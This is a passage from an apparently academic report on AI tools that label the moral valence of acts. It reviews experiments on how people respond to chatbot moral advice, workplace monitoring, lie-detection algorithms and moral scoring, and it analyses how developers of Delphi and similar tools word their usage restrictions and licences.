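The same applies if the firm uses the tool for guidance. Suppose Owen asks the tool before the meeting whether he may tell the client that Farida was late, and gets the answer "no". He keeps quiet, which is better for Farida than what he actually did. But if he does so only because of the answer, he has not learned to treat her fairly.

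The best reply is that sensible people rely on moral advice all the time. A new manager may ask an experienced one whether she is being too harsh. If Ruth is a close friend of Owen's, she has good reason to distrust her own opinion of him, and deferring to an accurate tool may be the most responsible thing she can do. Farida would be better off with a correct verdict that she did not understand than with a mistaken one that she did.

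It would also be unfair to Owen to prefer a manager's insight to the right result. So this objection shows that something is missing when Ruth stops at the label, not that relying on the tool is wrong. She can supply much of what is missing by finding out why the label is correct. Unlike the argument about blame, this objection applies directly to a human who relies on the tool, since she is the one who is supposed to understand.

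### Hearing reasons and answering them

Talat and colleagues object that people cannot contest a model's moral judgements. They are thinking mainly of society as a whole, but a similar argument applies to one person facing a penalty. If Ruth claims that Owen did wrong, she asks him and others to accept the claim. Sparrow and Flenady, again following Brandom, hold that other people's agreement can support a claim only if the person making it recognises their authority to dispute it. Anyone who gives Owen a reprimand he cannot dispute is demanding his acceptance without recognising that authority.

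Even if the tool is always accurate and nothing Owen could say would change the verdict, the firm still has a reason to hear him. It has no direct way of knowing that the tool is right about him. It can only infer this from how the tool's past verdicts compare with those of careful human judges, who normally hear from the people involved. If the firm stopped holding hearings because the tool was so reliable, it would also stop producing the judgements it needs to check whether the tool was still reliable.

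A hearing can also do more than correct the verdict. Owen may admit that he was wrong and ask Farida to forgive him. Strawson describes asking for forgiveness as acknowledging that one's attitude could properly be resented and repudiating it for the future. In Darwall's account, the person who was wronged has a standing that the rest of the community lacks. She can demand compensation, release the wrongdoer from it, or forgive him. Farida might care much more about an email to the client than about Owen's bonus, and the firm will not discover this from a label on his remark.

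The reply that models can state their reasons is much stronger now than when Talat and colleagues wrote about Delphi, whose explanations were a few words long. A current chatbot could give Owen several paragraphs of reasons and respond to his objections. This would be better than just "wrong", and possibly better than the explanation he would get from a busy manager.

Stated reasons are useful for contesting a verdict only if the verdict depends on them. For example, refuting a norm that ClarityEthic prints would normally not change its label. Managers also invent reasons after the event, so this fault is not unique to machines. But Owen needs someone, or something, that will withdraw the reprimand if the reasons for it turn out to be bad, and software that only explains a decision it cannot change will not do that.

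A firm could build a system that gave its actual reasons, considered Owen's answer and reversed the penalty when he was right. That would meet most of this objection, even without a human in charge. But the objection still applies if Ruth signs a reprimand that she cannot explain or withdraw.

Owen might accept every fact and every stated reason but still argue that the judges are wrong about the norm. Perhaps they think a senior analyst should always take the blame in front of a client, and he thinks this misleads clients about who is doing the work. He may have a good, new argument that could persuade both Ruth and the judges. But this tool counts as accurate only while its labels match the judges' labels. If Owen's argument led it to change its label before the judges changed theirs, its developers would have to record the change as an error.

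## How do people behave when machines advise, watch or score them?

The effect of a label depends largely on what people do with it. Ruth could use one as a reason to read Owen's emails or to leave them unread. Psychologists have studied similar choices in experiments with chatbots that give moral advice, software that watches workers, and algorithms that detect lies. Many of these experiments used imaginary cases, and in most of them nobody stood to lose anything, so they are better evidence of people's opinions and first reactions than of what Ruth would do to a colleague.

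### Moral advice

The early work used the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in various wordings whether such a sacrifice is right, and it gave answers on both sides. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), they then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers before asking for their judgement. They analysed only the 767 who could later say what the advice was and who had given it. These participants' judgements tended to follow the advice, whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

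In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) removed the arguments from half of ChatGPT's answers to test whether the arguments were what persuaded people. In May 2023, they asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a tram. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

| Named source | Form of the advice | After advice to sacrifice one | After advice not to |
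|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Giving reasons for the advice made no clear difference, so a bare "it's wrong" might influence people as much as a paragraph of explanation. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant and welcome any way out of it. However, the arguments came from a 2022 chatbot and were not very deep, so better ones might have had more effect. The experiment also excluded participants who misremembered the advice or its source. They had probably paid less attention, so the average effect on everyone who saw the advice may have been smaller.

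In the first experiment, the people who changed sides because of the advice mostly did not know it. Of all participants, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and most of them could have been right. In the bridge case with ChatGPT as the named source, 63% favoured pushing after advice in favour and 25% after advice against, a gap that requires only about one person in five to have changed sides. But Krügel and colleagues also compared the judgements that people thought they would have made on their own, and these differed between the groups almost as much as the real ones.

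*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, but decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change. People with a strong fear of being wrong were easier to influence, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or an expert.

A conversation may have a more lasting effect than a single answer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a control chatbot that avoided moral topics. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when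 the chatbot argued for leniency, and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. The control ratings barely changed.

The chatbot always argued high ratings down and low ratings up, which is also how extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer a second time. The control ratings would not show this drift because they averaged close to the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Their claim that participants did not notice the persuasion is weaker. It rests on participants finding both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is arguing with them. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer was small and inconsistent.

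The experiment suggests that a company or government could use a chatbot to make people more tolerant of some practice. But a changed rating is not in itself a sign of harm, since a talk with a sensible friend can change one too. Ordinary chatbots are also not told to argue with their users and are more likely to flatter them.

People may also trust such advice because it is well written. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave 286 Americans ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or was not wrong. In each pair, a philosophy student had written one explanation and GPT-4 the other. Before learning that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. At least one of the acts, an armed robbery, was plainly wrong, so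 the ratings are better evidence of how well GPT-4 explained a verdict than of whether people would accept its verdict in a hard case.

### Being watched at work

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, compared monitoring by people with monitoring by algorithms in four experiments. In the first, 107 people recalled being monitored in their own lives. In the next two, 157 and 117 people came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm monitored them. In the last, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Participants felt less autonomy under an algorithm in three of the four experiments, and they performed worse under one in both idea-generation experiments. In the first and last experiments, they reported a stronger intention to resist algorithmic monitoring than human monitoring.

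By contrast, *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reported five earlier experiments in which people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking by humans. They worried less about being judged negatively when only technology tracked them, so they expected to feel freer.

These results may be compatible. Raveendhran and Fast studied whether people would accept tracking, and machines appealed to people because they seemed not to judge. Schlund and Zitek studied monitoring that included evaluation. When they described the call centre's algorithm as a way to help staff develop, people felt less loss of autonomy and less desire to resist. If this explanation is right, a moral valence tool in a staff chat would lose the advantage of seeming not to judge, because judging is its purpose.

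Workers may also dislike having a machine take their behaviour out of context. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* that this helps explain whether online crowdworkers comply with, alter or resist algorithmic surveillance. Resistance could also make the tool less accurate. If staff move their arguments from the chat to the telephone, the classifier will have only their most careful messages to analyse.

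### Accusations of lying

Calling someone a liar is a moral charge, and people are usually slow to make it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested whether an algorithm would change this. They collected written statements about people's weekend plans, half of them lies, and trained a version of the language model BERT to detect the lies. It was right 67% of the time, but it labelled 47% of the true statements as lies. Then 2,040 people each judged one statement. A correct judgement earned them 50 pence and an accusation cost the writer money, so this experiment, unlike most of the others, had real consequences.

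Without the algorithm, people accused the writer of lying in 19% of cases, although they knew that half of the statements were lies. When the researchers showed everyone the algorithm's prediction, the rate rose to 30%. Another group could buy the prediction for 5 pence. About a third did, and they accused the writer 58% of the time. When the prediction was "lie", 85% of buyers accused the writer, compared with 40% of those who had received the same prediction without asking.

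Most of the rise to 58% came from receiving the prediction, rather than from buyers already being more suspicious. Von Schenk and colleagues offered the prediction to a fourth group, but told everyone who tried to buy it that it was unavailable. These people made an accusation 28% of the time, which was not clearly more often than those who had not tried to buy it (21%).

Some people do lie, so more accusations are not necessarily worse. Each group had 510 judges, and the following numbers are calculated from the published percentages.

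| Group | Lies that led to an accusation (of 255) | True statements that led to an accusation (of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone received the prediction | 94 | 61 |
| Judges could buy the prediction | 83 | 79 |

When everyone received the algorithm's prediction, correct accusations more than doubled and false ones hardly increased, which counts in the algorithm's favour. The results were worse when people had to ask for the prediction, because those who asked also followed most of the algorithm's mistakes. Lies were unusually common in this experiment. If only 5% of statements were lies, about 8% of the statements the algorithm labelled as lies would actually be lies.

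People given a prediction they didn't ask for may be too reluctant to accuse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people personal stories, for example about a car accident, with verdicts from an invented lie detector. They told some participants that it was right 54% of the time and others 89%. Participants then rated each story on a 100-point scale from lie to truth. On average, their ratings were 19 points closer to truth than the detector's when its verdict was "lie", but only 5 points closer to lie when its verdict was "truth".

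The participants also departed further from the detector's more confident verdicts. This is partly because anyone who always answers near the middle will be furthest from the most extreme verdicts. But that does not explain why the participants resisted accusations so much more than acquittals.

Their caution made the verdicts less accurate. On a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the better detector scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. Human review therefore protects some of the accused but causes more mistakes overall, at least when the machine is as good as this imaginary one. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to detect lies and also worry about the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

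A lie detector predicts a fact, and people might be less willing to follow a program's moral opinion than its factual prediction. If they treat the two alike, it matters whether they asked for the label. Tomas's aunt typed in the question herself, so she resembles the people who bought a prediction. Ruth's firm chose the tool for her, so she may be more inclined to doubt it.

### Applying rules and making moral decisions

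People may object less to a machine that only checks whether others follow agreed rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked 302 Americans to imagine a clothing company that wants to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. About half read that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to check that it followed them. The rest read that it needed someone to decide the standards. Participants then used a slider to rate whether a human (0) or an AI (100) would produce more ethical results in that role. The average was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding.

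So people preferred AI more for checking than for deciding, but on average they did not prefer it to a human for either. The figure for checking is close enough to 50 that the difference could be due to chance. AI did better in four other experiments, in which each participant read about only one kind of checker. In one about a bank, participants rated the bank 5.2 out of 7 with an AI checker and 4.2 with a human one. This is probably because people suspect humans of ulterior motives. The scenario encouraged this suspicion by mentioning that the bank paid its executives according to its profits.

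All of these cases were hypothetical, and participants considered them as customers, so they might feel differently about an AI that checked their own conduct. Much of everyday life also has no agreed standard to check against. No rulebook settles whether Lena should have told her brother's boss about his drinking, so judging her is closer to the work that people would rather leave to a human.

### Moral scores

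Purcell and Bonnefon (2023), in *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, asked a representative sample of 446 people in the United Kingdom whether it would be acceptable for AI to score various traits. For moral traits such as bravery or sexism, 40% found it unacceptable and 26% acceptable. More people objected to scoring traits related to mental health (49%), and only slightly fewer objected to scoring other traits such as leadership (35%), so much of the opposition may be to AI scoring in general.

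People were more willing to accept scoring if they expected the scores to be good. Three further experiments led Purcell and Bonnefon to doubt that opposition will therefore fade as the technology improves.

In two of these studies, 495 and 496 people answered questions about their moral outlook. The researchers sorted them into 16 profiles according to whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Participants saw a chart with one unlabelled bar for each profile, showing how common it was among 131,015 earlier respondents, and guessed which bar was theirs. In the first group, 88% chose a bar that was too low, underestimating how common their profile was. The second group could earn money for a correct guess, and its results were very similar.

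Guesswork would produce some of this pattern, because someone with the most common profile cannot guess too high, and most random guesses would be too low. But very few participants thought their profile was among the most common, which suggests that they did see themselves as unusual.

In the last experiment, 506 people predicted how well AI would score typical profiles, unusual profiles and their own. They generally expected it to do worse with unusual profiles. People who expected this more strongly also tended to think AI would do worse with their own profile, but the link was weak and seemed to hold only among those who thought AI had trouble with unusual profiles.

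Together these beliefs could keep people opposed to scoring however accurate the scores become. Someone may accept that a tool is right about 95% of people and still expect to be among the other 5%. Purcell and Bonnefon think this belief will last because people will keep wanting to be somewhat unique. They did not ask about scoring by humans, so their results do not show that people would rather have a human score them. They also asked about scoring in general, not about a particular use such as a dating profile or a job application.

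If most people wrongly think their values are rare, their opposition to these tools rests partly on a mistake, and that part is a poor argument for restricting the tools. But someone with ordinary values can still be in unusual circumstances. Tomas may care about loyalty as much as most people do and still be right that a tool would misjudge him, because it has no record of what his father told the nurses.

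### Which uses do people accept?

In the widest comparison, *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated descriptions of 100 uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Each person rated 12 descriptions, so each average comes from about 70 people. Several descriptions concern guiding, monitoring or evaluating people.

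| Purpose | Use of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Helping to resolve personal conflicts | 3.79 |
| Guiding | Giving relationship advice that someone follows without consulting a human | 3.52 |
| Monitoring | Measuring employees' productivity | 4.56 |
| Monitoring | Watching public spaces for possible crime | 4.35 |
| Monitoring | Watching public spaces for violations of social norms | 3.42 |
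| Evaluating | Reviewing employees' performance and deciding on promotions | 3.64 |
| Evaluating | Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 |

People were more comfortable with software that monitors for crime than with software that monitors for breaches of social norms. A moral valence tool would be closer to the second kind, though average comfort with that kind was only slightly below neutral.

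These ratings describe attitudes. Arguing that an employer may monitor productivity because most Americans accept it would repeat the aunt's mistake of treating common opinion as the answer to a moral question. The ratings may also change as people get used to the technology. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a use generally rated it as more acceptable. Those people may have discovered that it works well, or they may have tried it because they already approved of it. Employees could also get used to a classifier in their staff chat without it becoming any fairer to the people it wrongly flags.

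Justifying a decision by citing an AI's advice, as in "I'm breaking up with you because my AI recommended it", received one of the lowest ratings for a personal use, 2.08. Of the people who rated it, 81% said it reduces accountability, the highest share for any of the 100 uses. They were much more tolerant of asking a machine for advice than of using its answer as an excuse.

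## How have developers worded the restriction?

Before installing its software, Ruth's firm could have checked what the developers had written about using it. Developers of moral valence tools publish their restrictions on websites, in the ethics sections of papers and on model download pages. These restrictions sound similar but rule out different uses, and several would still allow the firm to use the software.

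### The Delphi demo

Delphi's makers kept revising the wording of its restriction after a bad start, leaving a long public record. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, opened the demonstration on 14 October 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). Each answer came with a link for sharing it on Twitter. Three days later, *Ask Delphi* (Downes, 2021) quoted the site's description of Delphi as "a computational model for descriptive ethics".

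Users soon found that Delphi gave offensive answers. It returned "good" for a white supremacist slogan, and it rated genocide as acceptable if the user added that it made everyone happy. In a feature that compared two acts, Delphi rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. AI2 apparently removed that feature soon afterwards.

One early disclaimer, which The Verge quotes, described the program as "intended to study the promises and limitations of machine ethics", which states a purpose but doesn't forbid any use. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021), published the week after the launch, quotes a firmer disclaimer, which told people not to use Delphi "for advice, or to aid in social understanding of humans". Read literally, the second half rules out the descriptive use that Delphi's makers had in mind, because a working model of people's moral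 judgements helps us understand people. They probably meant that nobody should rely on Delphi to learn how to behave around others.

By 4 November, visitors had to tick boxes before they could ask anything. Dawson (2021) reported in *An ‘ethical’ AI trained on human morals has turned racist* that the boxes asked them to confirm they understood that Delphi was a work in progress and had limitations. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, counted three boxes and quoted the terms, which now gave Delphi's purpose as investigating "the promises and more importantly, the limitations of modeling people's moral judgments". This wording is better than the version in The Verge, because "modeling people's moral judgments" describes what Delphi does and "machine ethics" does not. But someone who confirms that a tool has limitations has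 not promised to avoid any particular use of it. Tomas's aunt could have ticked such boxes sincerely and then typed in "not visiting your dying father".

By January 2022, a notice accompanied every answer from Delphi. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) quotes it in full. The notice first explained that the answers were "automatically extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers", which at least told readers whose opinions Delphi was predicting, and then warned of "inappropriate or offensive results".

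Offensiveness is a different problem from misuse. Users generally notice an offensive answer, but an unfair verdict on a particular person can look reasonable. Answering the aunt's question with "It's wrong" would offend hardly anyone, but Tomas could still lose his inheritance because of it.

AI2 changed Delphi as well as the warnings. Version 1.0.4 no longer gave some of the worst answers, and Dawson found that it now rated genocide as wrong even if it made everybody happy. It still rated Britain and America "good" and Nigeria, Mexico and Iraq "dangerous". Allen and Karlan worried that ordinary users, who were not looking for Delphi's flaws, might not find them and so treat it as an authority. This is a risk whenever developers correct only the most conspicuous errors, since those are the most likely to make people doubt the model's other answers.

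Karlan had also told Futurism that disclaimers would not stop people from seeing "Delphi says X" and assuming it had moral authority. The experiments in which people followed bare advice from ChatGPT give this some support, although the researchers were not testing disclaimers. People who saw Delphi's answers on Twitter had not had to tick any boxes first.

In its December newsletter, AI2 (2021) called Delphi "a first step toward machine morality" and described it as capable of "suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes". A reader who took this at face value would expect to be able to ask about their own situation, contrary to the disclaimer.

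### From "should not" to "not ready"

Jiang and colleagues used their strongest wording in the 2022 revision of their longer paper, by which time the demo had received more than four million queries. They write that they do not intend Delphi as an "independent moral authority" or as a source of ethical advice, and that people "should not" use it as either. They add that its outputs are strictly for research.

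"Should not" forbids a use, which "not intended" does not do. A screwdriver is not intended for opening paint tins, but using one that way breaks no rule. Developers can also easily restate their intentions later. In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues explain that Delphi is not intended for comparing two acts, yet the demo had a feature for doing so when it opened.

The sentence after the ban is more permissive. It leaves humans, "not algorithms", to decide "whether, when, and how" to apply such a system's moral sense in automated decision-making. Jiang and colleagues presumably wanted to keep people in control. But it was humans, the directors of Ruth's firm, who decided to apply the software to bonuses, and under this wording they could argue that they had done what the developers asked.

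In the final account, from 2025, Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be "an authoritative guide for day-to-day human ethical decision-making". They leave open whether an improved successor might one day give people direct ethical advice, and say that theorists and society at large should debate the question.

This is a reasonable position for scientists to take, but it is a weaker restriction than "should not", which applies however good the tool becomes. If the objection is only that tools are "not ready", someone with a better tool can say that theirs is. General models have improved enormously since Delphi, so a company could accept the 2025 statement and still conclude that it does not apply to a current chatbot.

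The 2025 paper also requires researchers to request the training data through a form that limits its use to research. The code and trained models are public, according to the paper, and an employer who wanted to label staff messages would need the trained model, not the 1.7 million judgements it was trained on.

### Restrictions on other tools

In *NORMBANK* (2023), Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues tried to solve part of the problem by changing the labels. Their collection of 155,000 social norms records whether a behaviour is "expected", "okay" or "unexpected" in a particular setting. For example, customers may drink coffee in a café, but a barista on duty may not. The collection is separate from Delphi's training data, which has a similar name. Earlier datasets used openly moral language. An entry in *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), which supplied more than half of Delphi's training data,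 might pair "it's rude" with running a blender at 5 a.m.

The neutral words make users less likely to read a label as a condemnation, but "norm" is still ambiguous. In the instructions to annotators, "expected" could mean either required by duty or very likely to happen, and "unexpected" could mean either forbidden or very unlikely. A manager who looked up the barista's coffee could not tell from the label alone whether it broke a rule or was merely uncommon.

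Ziems and colleagues write that nobody should use the norms for "prescriptive advice or personal guidance in any way". Before getting the data, users must sign an agreement confirming that they understand this. They also promise not to use the data for malicious purposes, such as mockery, discrimination or hate speech, but as the paper describes the agreement, they do not promise to avoid using it for advice. Another reason for caution, which the clause does not mention, is that when outside raters checked a sample of the entries, a majority found only about half of them fully correct.

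*MoVa*, the collection of datasets and prompts for detecting moral content, describes the misuse most clearly. Chen and colleagues warn that people might go beyond its intended scope by trying to "judge individuals on the basis of their writing or comments". They say the tool scores which moral concerns are relevant to a text and does not "render judgments of vice or virtue". They also consider aggregate results more reliable than results for single texts, and tell users not to rely on single-text results "without further scrutiny and oversight".

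Developers who share a model on Hugging Face, a website for downloading AI models, usually describe it on a page called a model card. On the card for his detector of ten virtues and vices, Ardag writes that people should not use it for "definitive judgments about the morality of individuals or groups". The card for *just-bert-base*, a small classifier that labels short scenarios as acceptable or unacceptable, rules out use in "real-world moral decision-making systems". That model correctly labeled 75% of ordinary test items and 58% of difficult ones, compared with about 50% for guessing.

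| Source | What the wording rules out | Form | Reason or limitation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi demo, 2021 | Use for advice | Website disclaimer, followed by boxes to tick | Delphi is an experiment that guesses what an average American might think |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2022 | Use as an independent moral authority or source of ethical advice | Statement in a paper | Delphi has biases, and humans should decide how to apply it |
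| Jiang and colleagues, 2025 | Use, for now, as an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions | Statement in a paper, with a request form for the data | Delphi is an experiment and is not ready |
| Ziems and colleagues | Prescriptive advice, personal guidance and malicious uses | Statement in a paper, with an agreement for users of the data | The norms describe what people expect, and they vary between groups and periods |
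| Chen and colleagues | Judging individuals by their writing, and moral assessment by automated scores alone | Statement in a paper | Classifiers make errors, models have biases, and moral assessment needs context |
| Ardag | Definitive judgements of the morality of individuals or groups | Model card | The model may be biased and sensitive to wording, and the categories are open to interpretation |
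| *just-bert-base* | Use in real-world moral decision-making systems | Model card | Predictions are statistical patterns, not objective moral judgements |

None of these developers put the restriction in a software licence, so a user who reads only the licence won't see it. The two models on Hugging Face have standard licences (GPL-3.0 for Ardag's, MIT for the other) that let people run the software for any purpose.

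### Whom the wording protects

Most of the clauses are about advice, so they suit guiding, where a person types in their own dilemma and might act foolishly on the answer. A ban on advice is much less relevant to monitoring and evaluating, where the person at risk is someone else.

A manager who runs a classifier on the staff chat wants to know which employees to watch, and is not asking it for moral advice. A school that turns incident reports into conduct grades could also truthfully say that it gives no pupil any "personal guidance". Ziems and colleagues' promise about malice would not stop the school either, because it believes the grades are good for the children.

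The boxes on the Delphi site had the same limitation. The aunt could confirm that she accepted the risk of a mistaken answer, but most of that risk fell on Tomas, who may never have heard of Delphi.

The clause Sun and colleagues wrote for ClarityEthic is much better in this respect. It names guiding, monitoring and evaluating individual conduct, so it covers the aunt, the manager and the school. Ardag's clause is the only one in the table that explicitly covers groups as well as individuals. Without this wording, a user could avoid a ban on judging individuals by rating a whole department or religious community and then treating each member accordingly.

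### Tentative judgements and partial reliance

Ardag's ban on "definitive" judgements leaves room for tentative ones. The manager of the staff chat could use his model, tell herself that each alert is only an indication, and never reach a definitive judgement about anyone. An employee with twenty alerts could still miss the promotion without anyone calling him immoral. Botzer and colleagues' assurance that they did not "explicitly" label users good or bad has a similar gap.

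The word "definitive" may simply be a sensible warning against overconfidence. Readers could easily miss it, though, because the same card reports an overall accuracy of 99.6%. The model found only 5% of the test examples of betrayal, the vice opposed to loyalty. Its accuracy on that category was still 99.7% because, by the card's figures, only about 3 texts in 1,000 expressed betrayal. A warning that included the 5% figure would probably discourage more people than one that relies on the word "definitive".

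The card is also inconsistent about what the model is for. Ardag lists social media posts among the texts people might analyse with it, then advises in capital letters against using it on social media data. He also lists "ethical assessment" as a possible use, which he explains as evaluating the ethical implications of decisions, policies or products. Assessing the ethics of Ruth's decision to discipline Owen comes close to assessing Ruth.

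A more basic problem with that use is that the model detects moral language, and people can announce a harsh decision in kind words. If a company sacks a hundred people in a memo about caring for "our family", the model may well detect care. That label would describe the memo correctly, but it wouldn't help anyone assess the sackings.

Chen and colleagues' wording has a different gap. They place judging individuals outside the tool's scope, but then add that any moral assessment needs careful human oversight and "should never rely solely on automated scoring". A reader could take the second statement as permission to judge individuals with the tool as long as a person is also involved.

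That involvement may amount to little. Suppose a firm rates its employees' conduct by averaging two scores out of 5, one from the tool and one from their manager. The manager dislikes conflict and gives everyone 3 or 4, while the tool's scores range from 1 to 5.

| Employee | Manager's score | Tool's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Carl | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Dina | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
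| Emil | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The manager thinks better of Emil than of Bea, but Bea comes top and Emil shares last place. Each score counts for half, so the firm does not rely "solely" on the tool. Yet the tool largely determines the order, because its scores vary more than the manager's. To prevent this, a clause would have to say what the human must do, for example look at the evidence and reach a view before seeing the tool's score. Chen and colleagues ask for oversight that is "careful" and "context-sensitive". The manager's habit of giving everyone a 3 or 4 does not meet that standard, but the firm may not notice.

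The ban on using *just-bert-base* in moral "decision-making systems" also has an unclear scope. It plainly covers software that sends reprimands automatically, but it may not cover a teacher who pastes a pupil's excuse into the model, reads "unacceptable" and then decides on a punishment herself. The teacher would say that she made the decision and that the model is not a decision-making system.

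### When the reason runs out

If the reason for a restriction is that a model makes errors or has biases, a developer who reduces them can reasonably claim to have weakened the case for the restriction. Some developers may want this. Jiang and colleagues' remark about a possible successor suggests that they would at least consider lifting their restriction.

A restriction based on the kind of information a tool outputs is less likely to become outdated as the tool improves. Ziems and colleagues give theirs mainly because their norms describe what people expect. A larger and more accurate collection would describe those expectations better, but it would still not establish what anyone ought to do. The same applies to the card's point that the predictions of *just-bert-base* are patterns in a dataset and not "objective moral judgments".

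Describing a tool as a record of common moral opinion does not fully justify the restriction. Talat and colleagues would object that a disclaimer cannot make a system that issues judgements merely descriptive. An employer who believes that common opinion is a good guide to right and wrong may also see nothing wrong with using a description of it. Whatever the employer believes, the person being judged may know facts that the text leaves out, and is entitled to a reply from someone who can change the verdict. Developers seldom give these two reasons, although they apply whether a tool describes norms or acts as a moral oracle.

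### What a complete clause would say

A complete clause would state whose opinions the output predicts and cover all three uses. It would apply to people other than the user, to tentative as well as firm judgements, and to cases where a human approves the result. It would also have to be consistent with the list of permitted uses printed beside it. Such a clause for an invented classifier trained on the same kind of data as Delphi might read as follows.

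> This model predicts how American crowdworkers would label a short description of an act. You may not use its output, alone or with other evidence, to tell people what to do, to monitor what identifiable people do, or to rate, reward or penalise anyone. This applies even if a person reviews the output or the conclusion is provisional. It also applies to groups, and to any model trained on this one. You may use the model for research that reports only totals and links no label to an identifiable person. The same terms would apply to a more accurate version, because the output cannot show what happened, what the person would say in reply, or whether the crowdworkers are right.

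The line about models trained on Delphi matters because developers reuse each other's work, as Delphi's makers did with existing datasets. Each model built on Delphi adds another step between the original annotators and the person being labeled, and its users can easily miss a warning in the first paper.

This clause would stop Ruth from using a label even as a reason to read Owen's emails. A developer who wanted to allow that would need to add an exception with conditions. The exception could say that the output may prompt an inquiry but may not be used as evidence in it, that the person concerned must be told about the label, and that nobody may keep the label on file if the inquiry finds nothing.

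A restriction must also specify whether it covers filters for abusive language. Jiang and colleagues present hate speech detection as one of Delphi's positive uses, and suggest that similar systems could alert people to calls for violence. Such a filter labels text, but a website that uses the label to hide a post or suspend its author has monitored and penalised a person. A blanket ban on monitoring would prohibit this. An exception for "harmful content" would let the manager of the staff chat continue the same practice under a new name, so the clause would have to specify which content counts, who checks each alert and what may happen to the person who wrote the message.

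## What makes anyone obey the restriction?

A restriction in a research paper binds nobody who hasn't agreed to it. If Ruth's firm ignored the restriction on ClarityEthic, Sun and colleagues, who wrote it, could complain in public but would have no contract to enforce. A cautious lawyer at the firm could still refuse to approve the software because of the restriction, and Owen could quote it to show that his employer had fair warning.

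Developers can control who receives a tool, put conditions in its licence, or close the accounts of customers who misuse it. Legislators can ban a use whatever the developer thinks.

### Gates and licences

With an access gate, people must apply before they can download something, as Delphi's makers require for their training data. The developer can reject applicants and knows who has a copy, but only until someone shares one. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum.

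A licence can restrict how people use copies of a model, including modified ones. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people use and share a model but list uses they must avoid. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022. The licence forbids using the model to harm people on the basis of their social behaviour or predicted personality, or to make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a modified version of it, must pass on the same restrictions. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also covers both the original medical models and "Model Derivatives".

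The restriction is hard to enforce because public weights run on the user's own computer, where the developer can't see what anyone does with them. To stop an employer from scoring its staff with BLOOM, the licensor would have to find out about it, prove it and pay for a lawsuit. The employees have more reason to sue, but they are not parties to the licence and usually could not enforce it. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the licence works only as a contract, and it may not bind someone who got the model from a site that had removed the terms.

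A licence is still worth having. Large companies usually check licences before they build on other people's software, and a clear breach gives the developer a legal claim.

### What the chatbot companies forbid

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers has more control, because it can examine requests and block users. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) lists account bans and query limits as typical penalties.

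In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five providers and found that they differed substantially in strictness and specificity. Clauses on judging people vary in much the same way across Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024), OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

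| Organisation | Scoring, profiling or tracking people | Decisions about people |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Bans "AI-based social scoring for general purposes done by public authorities", and profiling by protected characteristics such as race | Bans use in larger decision-making systems "without a human in the loop" |
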